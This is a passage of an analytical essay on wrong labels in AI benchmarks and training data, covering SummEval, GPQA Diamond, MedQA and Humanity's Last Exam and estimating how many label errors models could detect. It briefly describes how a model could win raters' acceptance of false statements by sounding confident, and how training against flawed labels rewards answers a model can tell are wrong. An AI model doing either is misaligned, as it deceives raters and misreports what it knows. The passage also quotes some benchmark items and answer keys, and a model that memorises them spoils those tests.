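Nahum and colleagues also report high agreement for the models, with a kappa of 0.71 across GPT-4's four prompts and 0.75 across PaLM 2's. This is weaker evidence than it looks because one model's answers to four versions of a question are not independent, as four people's would be. Across four different models, including the much smaller Mistral and Llama 3, kappa was 0.52. The models' joint answer scored 0.83 against the corrected labels on a version of F1, while the crowd's majority vote scored close to chance. This is better evidence of quality, though the comparison favors the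 models somewhat because the corrected set keeps every original label they agreed with.

The researchers found a similar ordering on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries that both crowdworkers and experts had rated from 1 to 5. When the models' rating differed from the crowd's by more than one point, the models were closer to the experts' rating more often than the crowd was, at every level of confidence. The crowdworkers had to have 10,000 approved tasks, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the result. However, the ratings cover fluency, coherence and relevance as well as factual consistency.

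### How correction changed the models' scores

After the corrections, GPT-4's accuracy on the 640 examples rose from 73% to 83%, and PaLM 2's from 71% to 81%. The method guaranteed part of that rise, because the experts rechecked only labels that contradicted the two models' joint answer, so each correction improved that answer's score. Accuracy also rose for models that weren't used to select the labels, from 74% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 62% to 68% for a newer version of Mistral. However, both may have similar tendencies to the models used for the selection.

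The accuracy of DeBERTa, a small model that Nahum and colleagues trained on the original labels, moved the other way, falling from 76% to 73%. In the researchers' ranking of nine models by how well each separated consistent from inconsistent texts, it dropped from second to eighth. It had learned a pattern in the labellers' judgements that did not match whether the texts were consistent. Among examples with sound labels, 36% were consistent, and DeBERTa predicted "consistent" for 35%. Among the mislabelled ones, 58% were really consistent, but it still predicted "consistent" for only 36%.

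This resembles the incentive to misreport, since a model trained on flawed labels scored better against them than against the corrected ones. It doesn't show that DeBERTa could identify the right answers but gave wrong ones instead. A second version of DeBERTa, which had earlier been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 87% against both sets of labels. The wrong labels still reduced that version's performance, which improved by up to 4% when the researchers reversed the training labels that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had most confidently rejected. Reversing the same number of labels at random didn't help.

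### Newer comparisons of models and human fact-checkers

*Verifying the Verifiers* covers a wider range, with 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. The researchers had four models judge each example, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At least one model rejected the label for 40% of the examples. Other models then screened the judging models' written arguments for gaps and faulty logic, which left 344 examples for people to examine.

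The human reviewers found 117 wrong labels, or 6.7% of the whole set. The model was wrong in 68 cases, and 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. One ambiguous example depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Errors were hard to tell from ambiguity at first. The two reviewers of each example initially agreed on only 52.4% of examples, and the team reconsidered 171 cases in a second round. Fixing the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, from second place to fifth among nine models, behind OpenAI's larger o1.

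In most of the 117 errors, the original labellers had wrongly called a statement unsupported. The same was true of 58% of the errors that Nahum and colleagues found. Untrained crowdworkers tend to make the opposite mistake and accept too much. Published datasets probably contain many wrong "unsupported" labels partly because of how they combine several people's judgements. In TRUE's version of SummEval, for example, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top score, so a single overcautious expert can produce a wrong label.

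Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to recheck the labels in SummEval and in QAGS-C, a smaller set of 235 news summaries. When both models disagreed with a label, human adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. Across the two datasets, the adjudicators sided with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where the models reported an error that the labellers had not marked, but in only 27 of the 40 where the models found no error in a summary that the labellers had marked as containing one.

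Two of the authors acted as adjudicators, and they could see the original label and both models' reasons. The tie-breaking rule also favoured the models. If the adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the majority of five votes decided the case, with one vote each for the two adjudicators, the two models and the original label. If both models disagreed with the label, their answer therefore won by three votes to two.

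An experiment in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a model's argument can sway a reviewer. PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports on questions they had posed in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden test items with known answers, and about four in five of these contained a planted error. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test items correctly. Rejecting every test item would have scored about 80%, so they must have accepted at least roughly a quarter of the planted errors.

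The specialists then saw the verdicts and arguments of an AI agent that could search the web. The agent was right on 71% of the hidden claims the specialists had got wrong, and wrong on 26% of those they had got right. After reading its arguments, they corrected 80% of the mistakes it had caught. But when the agent disagreed with a correct judgement, they accepted its verdict 17% of the time. Reviewers who read a model's reasons, as in the two studies above, may therefore uphold some wrong objections.

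The 71% and 26% are direct estimates of d and f, which few other studies of this kind provide. But they come from claims whose errors were mostly planted, so multiplying them by the specialists' 39% error rate would greatly overstate the number of detectable errors in ordinary data. Huang and colleagues also tried a stronger agent on two older datasets with ordinary labels, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench. Its estimated accuracy was initially 84.6% on SciFact and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench, and rose to 94.7% and 93.0% after a review of its disagreements with the labels.

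| Data and study | Disputed labels | Share of disputes upheld | Detectably wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 datasets, *Verifying the Verifiers* | 19.7% | 34% | 6.7% |
| QAGS-C, Atasoy and colleagues | 8.9% | 71% | 6.4% |
| SummEval, Atasoy and colleagues | 9.2% | 87% | about 8% |
| SciFact, Huang and colleagues | 15.4% | 66% | at most 10.1% |
| Factcheck-Bench, Huang and colleagues | 18.0% | 61% | at most 11.0% |

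The last two rows are upper limits on the errors found, because Huang and colleagues excused the agent not only when the label was wrong but also when the statement was ambiguous, subjective or uncheckable. The SummEval figure extrapolates from 100 reviewed cases to all 242 disputes. Despite very different ways of selecting disputes, the detectable share is between about 6% and 11%, close to the lower half of the range that Nahum and colleagues found.

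A model's tools also affect how many errors it can detect. SAFE, a checker from 2024, splits an answer into single facts and judges each from short search results. When both ran on GPT-4.1, SAFE was 55.9% accurate on Huang and colleagues' own benchmark of research claims, against 83.4% for their agent, which queries whole documents with detailed questions. The benchmark somewhat favours the agent, because the specialists had revised its labels after reading that agent's arguments, but checkers like SAFE do often label a claim unsupported when the search has only failed to find the evidence.

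The best available comparison for ordinary chatbot use is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report. OpenAI had a model with web access look for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use, and had people judge the same claims independently. The model and the people agreed on 75% of the claims. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the model tended to identify more real errors than the people did, but OpenAI doesn't report how many more.

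The number of detectable errors depends on that missing share. If reviewers upheld 46% of the model's objections, which is the average across Nahum and colleagues' four datasets, about 11.5% of the human judgements would be detectably wrong. The lowest and highest shares in the table above would give 8.5% and 22%. The calculation assumes that each claim is clearly true or false and that the upheld objections are right. It also uses success rates from different tasks, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

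Some disagreements may reflect different standards rather than mistakes. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people and several models judged whether sources supported the claims in AI search results. Gemini 3 Flash matched one annotator on 90.2% of a sample and the other on 95.0%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted. The researchers thought the model was applying a stricter rule against overstatement to borderline claims, so they didn't treat these as human errors.

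### Why raters miss factual errors

Checking a fact takes more effort than judging how an answer reads, and raters have little time. Nahum and colleagues allowed their crowdworkers six minutes per example, but the workers took 2 minutes 20 seconds on average, or three minutes for approved submissions. The reviewers in *Verifying the Verifiers* spent about four minutes per example even though they were given a model's reasoning, and Huang and colleagues say that checking a single claim in a research report can take hours.

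Raters who are short of time rely on cues such as tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The researchers checked 300 of the examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors overall, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers in the models' usual tone, but the crowdworkers reported more.

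This bias is predictable. A model controls the tone of its answer, though not the topic of the question, so it could learn to get raters to accept false statements by sounding confident. Complex language did not have the same effect on the crowdworkers' estimates in these tests.

Crowdworkers' general impression of an answer can also affect their judgement of its facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that belonged to a different question. Workers had been told to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms, so the mismatch should have lowered the answer's score for relevance but not for accuracy. They still reported more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suspect that people decide early on that an answer is bad and then expect to find mistakes in it.

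In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) warn that even very careful annotators can miss a subtle error when the source text is long. The source texts in their dataset average 9,300 characters and run to as many as 94,000, and they had people label each example up to six times.

Even careful annotation can miss many errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) corrected an existing set of human-marked errors, then reviewed further candidates suggested by a language model. The number of errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so the earlier set had contained at most 76% of them. Two people who independently labelled 150 of the examples agreed 88% of the time, so most of the additions were probably not mistakes.

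The other project involves RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked unsupported passages in model-written text. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), a refined version differs from the original in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original annotators had marked no error. Of the newly marked passages, 39% generalised beyond the source and 25% had a mistake in numbers or logic. Both kinds are easy to miss because the sentence remains plausible.

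Even careful checking fails if the reference text is wrong, which was a risk with SimpleQA's Wikipedia sources. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and used a model to search for Wikipedia passages that contradicted them. The model flagged 44 facts, and the researchers confirmed 23 of these by hand, or 3.3% of the 700. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, and the true share may be higher because the model could have missed some conflicts.

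Such conflicts also appear in datasets. In FEVEROUS, a set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, Semnani and colleagues estimate that other Wikipedia content contradicts 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. One involves François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table in another Wikipedia article dates the title's creation to 1492, the year of his birth. The label for a claim about that date depends on which page the annotator read. The researchers also found conflicts for 4.0% of the questions in AmbigQA, which are supposed to have one answer each.

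A contradiction shows that at least one side is wrong, but not which one. If the page behind the label were wrong in half of these contradictions, about 3.7% of the "supported" labels in FEVEROUS would be attached to false statements. These would not be label errors if the label meant only "Wikipedia supports this", but they would matter for a model trained to answer truthfully, because training would penalize it for giving the correct date.

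It is unclear how many of these errors a stronger model would detect. Semnani and colleagues assembled a larger collection of contradictions, of which 54.7% were conflicting numbers. Many of those numbers differed by only one, such as adjacent years. The paper's best automatic system scored 75.1% at telling contradicted facts from consistent ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

### Errors in the labels used for training

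Most of these figures come from published test sets, which other people can check. AI companies rarely release the human ratings they use to train chatbots, but *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about them. OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise other models' answers, then ran it on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a human rater had marked "flawless". Most of this data was not computer code, the critic's speciality.

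Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without the critic, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to 6% of the "flawless" answers.

Neither figure is the share of training labels with a factual error. The 24% applies only to answers the critic had faulted, and OpenAI did not report how many there were. If the critic had faulted half of the answers, for example, the confirmed problems would affect 12% of all answers. The problems could also be of any kind, including failures to follow instructions. Part of the difference between 24% and 6% may come from contractors deferring to the critic, as Huang and colleagues' specialists sometimes did to their agent.

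Even so, the 6% is informative because it comes from ordinary raters with no help. If a second, equally skilled rater would mark down 6% of the answers that the first called flawless, the share with real faults is probably higher, since both may miss the same faults. McAleese and colleagues found a similar limit when contractors looked for bugs in code. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes per task but still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the critic model did, partly because they wrote fewer comments and partly because they lacked specialised knowledge.

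Training often relies on a single score for overall quality, in which factual accuracy is only one factor. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score answers from 1 to 5 and another mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Answers that sounded more assertive also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers scored equally well. The researchers consider this preliminary evidence that such training rewards sounding assertive, but other differences between the models could also explain the result.

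There is also some evidence that errors with a pattern do more harm in training than random errors. Chen and colleagues supplied four sets of deliberately flawed training labels with their dataset. Some sets had random errors, and others had errors that depended on the content of the example. The content-dependent errors did significantly more harm to the programs the researchers trained to detect unsupported statements.

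Some crowdworkers use language models themselves, which complicates all these comparisons. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) used keystrokes and wording to estimate that 33–46% of the summaries in a Mechanical Turk task came from workers using a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at about 30% when workers had no instructions about using models. Asking them not to use models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the figure by about half.

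Both estimates are from 2023 and concern writing, so the rate for yes-or-no judgements today could be quite different. Nahum and colleagues disabled copying on their own task page to reduce the risk. When workers copy a model's verdicts, the labels become more like that model's answers. Suppose that 13% of labels would be detectably wrong if people did all the work, but that 30% of all labels instead came from the model being tested. Those labels would match the model's own answers, so it could not detect errors in them, and the detectable share would fall to about 9% even if the labels were no more accurate. A stronger model could still detect the copied mistakes. The follow-up study also found that workers who used models gave better but more uniform responses, so the remaining errors may be fewer but more alike, and therefore easier for a model in training to learn.

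## GPQA and labellers facing questions beyond their expertise

The crowdworkers in the fact-checking studies had the source text, so a patient worker could have reached the right answer, but patience helps much less with a graduate-level chemistry question. Researchers often have people answer such questions without seeing the answer key, usually to compare them with models. If those people supplied the labels, the error rate e would be one minus their accuracy.

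*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered 34.5% of MMLU questions correctly, so if their answers were used as labels, 65.5% would be wrong. Guessing alone scores 25% on four-option questions, so if the workers guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to only about 13% of the questions. Even the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%.

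Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, but no group of experts sat the whole test. For questions taken from a real exam, they used the score of test-takers at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% for the US Medical Licensing Examination. For the rest, they made an educated guess. If the estimate is right, strong candidates would mislabel about one question in ten in their own subject. That is about seven times the 1.42% rate of wrong answer keys that Gema and colleagues found in the published test. The key is more accurate than the candidates because question writers usually start from a known answer.

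### How experts and non-experts scored on GPQA

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. They paid experts to write questions in their own fields. A second expert in the same field answered each question and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question before a third expert answered it.

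Three skilled non-experts also attempted each question. From the New World's *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark* describes them as PhD candidates in other domains. They could search the web freely and spent an average of over 35 minutes on each question.

One GPQA question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell them apart. A short-lived state's energy is spread over a range of roughly ħ divided by its lifetime, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds). The spreads here are about 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 7 × 10⁻⁸ electronvolts, and only the largest option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, exceeds them. A physicist who remembers this relation can answer in a minute or so, while a biologist first has to work out what to search for.

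The non-experts answered 34% of the questions correctly, almost the same as the Mechanical Turk workers on MMLU, and the experts answered 65% correctly. Rein and colleagues then read all the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the cases where an expert had disagreed with the question's writer, the expert had described making a mistake. Discounting those cases raises the experts' accuracy to 74%. Both expert figures cover every question the team collected, including some it later dropped.

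In the remaining 26%, either the writer's answer was wrong, the question was faulty, or the second expert was wrong and didn't realise it. If a single expert had supplied the labels, e could therefore have been anywhere up to 35%, depending on how often the writer was at fault.

Virologists did worse on a test of practical laboratory problems. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, most with an image, about what went wrong in an experiment or what to do next. The 68 contributors averaged nearly six years of graduate-level research experience, and other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio, which works on pandemic prevention, then gave virologists questions tailored to the areas they considered themselves most expert in. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's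 o3, a leading model of 2025, scored 43.8% on the full test.

Virologists can know their work well and still score 22.1% on these questions. The answer key for each question is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are poor at identifying this consensus. A filter also removed any questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Still, a laboratory that asked one virologist to label these questions would get mostly wrong labels, and o3 could have corrected many of them.

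### How many non-expert labels a model would correct

Developers usually report model scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score in September 2026, at 95.45%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 95.20%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on Diamond because scores have levelled off near the top.

Comparing this 95% with the non-experts' 34% would be misleading because the figures are for different sets of questions. Rein and colleagues included a question in Diamond only if at most one of its three non-experts had answered it correctly, so non-experts' accuracy on Diamond can't exceed a third.

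It is probably well below that. Suppose a non-expert had a 34% chance of being right on every question. All three would be wrong on 29% of questions (0.66³), and exactly one would be right on 44% (3 × 0.34 × 0.66²). Among the questions that meet the rule, the average accuracy would be 20%, purely because of how they were selected. New non-experts would still score 34% on these questions, since in this simplified case they are no harder than the rest. In reality some questions are harder than others, so new non-experts would probably score lower than 34% on Diamond.

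When the labeller and the model answer the same questions, their accuracies alone set limits on the detectable share, e × d. Let L be the labeller's accuracy and M the model's. The labels are right on a fraction L of the questions, so the model must be right and the label wrong on at least M − L of them. The detectable share also can't exceed M or 1 − L.

| Labeller and test | Labeller's accuracy (L) | Model's accuracy (M) | Labels detectably wrong (e × d) |
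|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts on Diamond, highest possible accuracy | 33% | 95% | 62–67% |
| Non-experts on Diamond, estimated from the selection rule | 20% | 95% | 75–80% |
| Virologists in their own specialties | 22% | 44% (o3) | 22–44% |
| Mechanical Turk workers on MMLU | 34.5% | 44% (GPT-3) | 9–44% |

Non-experts would therefore give detectably wrong labels to about 120 to 160 of the 198 Diamond questions. The virology range is rougher because the virologists answered tailored subsets of the questions, while o3 answered all of them. All of these ranges depend on the published key being correct, and the Diamond figures would be too high for new questions if models had memorised some of the published answers.

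On Diamond, almost every disagreement between the model and a labeller would also be the labeller's error. The best model's answers differ from the answer key on only nine questions, so at most nine of its disagreements with the non-experts could be false alarms or cases where both were wrong. Even if the non-experts were as accurate as possible, at least 93% of the disagreements would be detectable label errors, compared with 62% in the earlier worked example.

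A majority vote among the original three non-experts would have failed on every Diamond question, because at least two of them were wrong each time. Three new non-experts would do better, but agreement between people who don't know the subject may only mean that they found the same option tempting.

That possibility also affects what a model learns from such labels. If 34% of the labels are right and the rest are spread evenly over three wrong options, each wrong option gets 22%, so the correct answer is still the best guess at the label. But GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to look plausible to non-experts. If half of the labellers choose the same wrong option, a model that can recognise both that option and the correct answer will score higher against the labels by giving the wrong one.

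### Errors in GPQA's own key

Diamond's published answers are much more reliable than the non-experts' would be, because at least one expert besides the writer agreed with each. A question qualified if both experts agreed with the writer, or if one agreed and the other made a demonstrable mistake. According to labindex, an online index of AI tests, the experts scored 81.3% on Diamond. With two experts per question, that means one of them answered incorrectly on about 74 of the 198 questions. The published answers to those questions rest on the writer and one other expert, who could have agreed with a wrong answer by luck or for a bad reason.

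Some researchers have looked for errors by checking where models disagree with the answer key. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, ran seven models on Diamond and four other tests. On Diamond questions 17 and 106, all seven models agreed on an answer that differed from the recorded one. The researchers checked questions 17, 89 and 126 by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong label only for question 17. Question 89 was ambiguous, and question 126 repeated one of its wrong options, which doesn't make the key wrong.

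One of the two unanimous disagreements therefore has support as a label error. The other, question 106, was not checked by hand. Counting both as errors would double the rate from the confirmed 0.5% to 1.0%. Wang and colleagues warn against this because models can share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. Plausible wrong answers can also mislead models as well as people. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions, apparently because stronger models had converged on such answers.

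Unanimity can also miss errors, since a single model can clear a question by happening to match a wrong key. The counts from the other tests suggest that this happens often. Wang and colleagues flagged only one of their 500 MedQA questions, although the physicians who relabelled MedQA found likely label errors in 2.9% of it, which would be about 14 in 500. But Wang and colleagues flagged 66 of 500 questions in MedXpertQA, a harder medical test on which the seven models averaged only 49%. The number of flags seems to depend more on a test's difficulty than on the quality of its labels.

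The most thorough published check of Diamond was a by-product of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a project to obtain correct and flawed solutions to hard questions. The researchers hired 20 experts, 17 of them with a PhD in a relevant field, to review all 198 questions. The experts disagreed with the question's writer on seven (3.5%), which the researchers marked as unreliable. For several of the seven, one of the original GPQA validators had also expressed doubt.

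This check could have missed errors because the experts judged whether a step-by-step solution, which GPT-4 had drafted from the writer's own explanation, was sound, rather than answering the questions from scratch. A fluent argument for a wrong answer may have persuaded some of them, much as an AI agent's arguments swayed Huang and colleagues' specialists. On the other hand, the new expert may have been wrong in some of the seven disagreements.

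Model scores give a firmer upper limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview disagreed with the key on only nine of the 198 questions, so it can have detected at most nine wrong labels, or 4.5%. If all seven disputed questions had wrong keys and the model answered each correctly, e × d would be 3.5%, falling to 0.5% if this were true only of question 17.

Labindex attributes a higher estimate to the research group Epoch AI, that about 8% of Diamond's questions (around 16) may be invalid. If so, the best model must have matched the key on at least seven of them. This is possible because a flawed question can still have a predictable answer. One GPQA physics question refers to the Kraus operators of a quantum state, although only a process that changes a state has them. The first expert to check it missed this mistake and later said that one could still find the intended answer by eliminating the other options.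 A model could do the same. It could also have memorised the answer or learned which mistakes question writers tend to make, and in those cases a high score may include wrong answers that match the key.

### What accuracy hired experts reach

AI companies can avoid some of these errors by paying specialists to label difficult questions. They rarely publish details of who labels their data, so most of the evidence comes from research projects that hired their own experts.

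Rein and colleagues paid GPQA's contributors almost $100 an hour on average and spent about $120,000 in total, or roughly $270 for each of the 448 questions. At that price, 100,000 labels would cost $27 million, which a large developer could afford. Recruiting experts may be harder than paying them, because people with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs and don't need the extra income. SecureBio found many of its virologists by talking to people at a scientific conference.

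A label's accuracy also depends on whether the question is in the expert's field. GPQA's non-experts were training as specialists, but they scored 34% because the questions came from other fields. A company that hires people with doctorates but gives them questions outside their subject could get labels of about that quality. Even experts in the same field may know different things, which is one reason GPQA's validators matched the question writers' answers only 65% of the time.

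Label accuracy also depends heavily on whether the expert chooses the question. GPQA's writers could ask about things they knew well, and later reviewers disputed 3.5% of their answers on Diamond. The way the Diamond questions were selected lowers that figure, but it is still far below the 35% disagreement rate of the experts who answered other people's questions. Labellers who check a model's answers are in the same position as those experts, because users choose the questions.

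The specialists tested by Huang and colleagues also chose their own questions, yet they judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the relevant field. They received six reports and checked only the three they felt most confident about, knowing they had to pass hidden tests to receive full payment.

The experts' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of reviewing objections from increasingly capable AI agents. Experts can therefore supply much better labels with a model's help. But those labels are no longer independent of the models, and any model mistake the expert accepts becomes part of the answer key.

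Recchia and colleagues found signs of this when they asked clinicians to answer 319 MedQA questions. The clinicians could search the web, and they also read an answer from GPT-4, which was wrong on 80% of the questions according to the key. They spent a median of 29 minutes per question. Individual clinicians' answers matched the key 51–59% of the time.

For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. One clinician, who answered all 319 questions, then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the key 58% of the time, up from 46%. The other clinicians, who divided the same questions among themselves, showed no significant change.

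These scores don't give an error rate for medical labels in general. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-4 had disagreed with the key, so wrong keys were probably more common among them. Also, most of the clinicians had trained in the UK, while MedQA follows US practice. In 97 cases, neither of the two clinicians who answered a question gave the key's answer, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key was wrong.

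Experts did far better on a task where they could test their answers. For the same project, pairs of programmers judged whether 650 short programs solved a given problem. Half the programs contained a bug, which the researchers had confirmed by running tests. The programmers had to support each verdict with test cases that the program passed or failed. Both programmers agreed with the researchers' verdict on all but 32 programs (5%). A virologist who has to say why an experiment failed can't check the answer nearly as quickly.

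## Rival estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in 2025. It is larger and harder than GPQA Diamond. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote its 2,500 public questions, of which 41% are mathematics and the rest range from chemistry to classics. HLE's reviewers did not have to work out the answers themselves, whereas for every GPQA Diamond question at least one expert besides the writer had done so and agreed with the key. Published estimates of the share of HLE questions with faulty answers run from 15% for the whole test to 29% for part of it.

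### How the organisers chose the questions

The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question they accepted. Before human reviewers saw a question, an automatic check tested it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model failed to match the writer's answer. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model matched it, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in their paper on the test, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

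People with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then scored the questions and gave feedback, with one to three reviewers for each question in the first round. Reviewers didn't have to verify the question writer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes, according to the preprint of the same paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection from about 6,000 candidates. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and checked each report by hand.

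They also removed questions that were easy to look up. If a model failed a question without web search but matched the answer key with web search, someone checked whether the answer was easy to find online. This step probably raised the error rate slightly. When a key contradicts the published literature, a model that finds the published answer doesn't match the key, so the question isn't flagged for checking and stays in the test.

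### How selecting for model failure concentrates wrong keys

The automatic check has a similar effect on a larger scale. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong key. Nearly all of these would get past the models, because a model doesn't match a wrong key if it answers correctly or makes a different mistake from the writer's. If all 2,100 got through, the other 10,900 questions that passed came from 67,900 attempts with sound keys, a pass rate of 16%. Wrong keys would then make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%, more than five times their original share.

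In general, if e is the error rate before the check and p is the share of sound questions that every model fails, the error rate afterwards is

e / [e + (1 − e) × p]

The result depends heavily on p, which falls as models improve. With e still at 3%:

| Sound questions that every model fails (p) | Sound questions that survive | Wrong keys among the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33,950 | 6% |
| 16% | about 10,900 | 16% |
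| 5% | 3,395 | 38% |
| 1% | 679 | 76% |

Writers as careful as HLE's could therefore produce a much less reliable test if the organisers used stronger models for the check.

The 3% is invented, since nobody has measured the error rate among the original attempts. Many attempts were probably revised versions of earlier questions, because the organisers encouraged writers to change a question when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This doesn't weaken the argument, because a writer with a sound question may need several tries to find a version the models get wrong, whereas one with a wrong answer key usually succeeds on the first try.

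Some wrong keys would fail the check because a model would make the same mistake as the writer. Models are least likely to detect these errors. Removing them lowers the error rate a little and probably raises the detection share, d, among the remaining errors.

Human reviewers could in principle bring the error rate back down to 3%, but they would have to accept questions with wrong answer keys only about a sixth as often as sound ones. If they accepted them half as often as sound ones, 9% of the accepted questions would still have wrong keys. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a graduate-level question may struggle to achieve even that smaller reduction.

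Selection also affected the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, which found wrong answer keys in about a quarter of the flagged questions it checked. Berriche and colleagues warn that this is not the error rate of the whole benchmarks, which also contain unflagged questions. HLE has no comparable group of unflagged questions, because models had to fail nearly every question before it was included.

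### FutureHouse's 29% and the organisers' 18%

HLE's organisers made their own estimate before the release by hiring students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. The student, the question's writer and the organisers went back and forth over each suspected error until they agreed. The organisers used the results of one round to remove or revise similar questions, then repeated the exercise on a new sample. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives the sample size as 200 per round, while the preprint gives 300. The final estimate was an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%, with a sampling margin of four or five percentage points. At that rate, about 385 of the public questions would be in dispute.

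In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published a much higher figure for part of the test. Its own agent and a team of experts examined 321 chemistry and biology questions that didn't involve images, and it concluded that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the finding and the smaller, vetted set of questions FutureHouse released with it. FutureHouse blamed the errors on the rule that questions had to defeat the models, which it thought had led writers to set "gotcha" questions that confused even themselves and the reviewers.

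The organisers responded with another review, of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted every question that even one expert objected to. Phan and colleagues argue that this way of counting is close to what FutureHouse did. If so, the number of reviewers explains about seven of the eleven points between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. The remaining four could be chance, since the usual 95% margin for a random sample of 321 questions is about five points, somewhat wider than the one FutureHouse gave.

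The seven points are questions on which one expert objected and the objection was not upheld. They make up about 28% of the questions that received an objection. The organisers say that in several cases a single reviewer knew of confirming evidence that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. They add that some answers come from the contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may not confirm them. This is a good reason not to count an unconfirmed answer as wrong, but it is a weaker reply to FutureHouse, because FutureHouse says it counted answers that the literature contradicts.

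Discussion can also lead reviewers to accept a wrong answer. The organisers' process lets the question's writer reply, and the writer knows the subject best but also has the most reason to defend the answer. FutureHouse also had an interest, since its analysis showed what its literature agent could do. Neither side published a figure for wrong answers that excluded ambiguous or unverifiable questions.

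### An ampule's beyond-use date

One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the beyond-use date of a single-dose ampule "from the time of puncture in a sterile environment". The beyond-use date is the time after which staff must not use a preparation. The answer key gives one hour. In the explanation, the question's writer cites the United States Pharmacopeia's chapter on sterile preparations and adds that using the ampule immediately is best practice but not the same as a one-hour limit.

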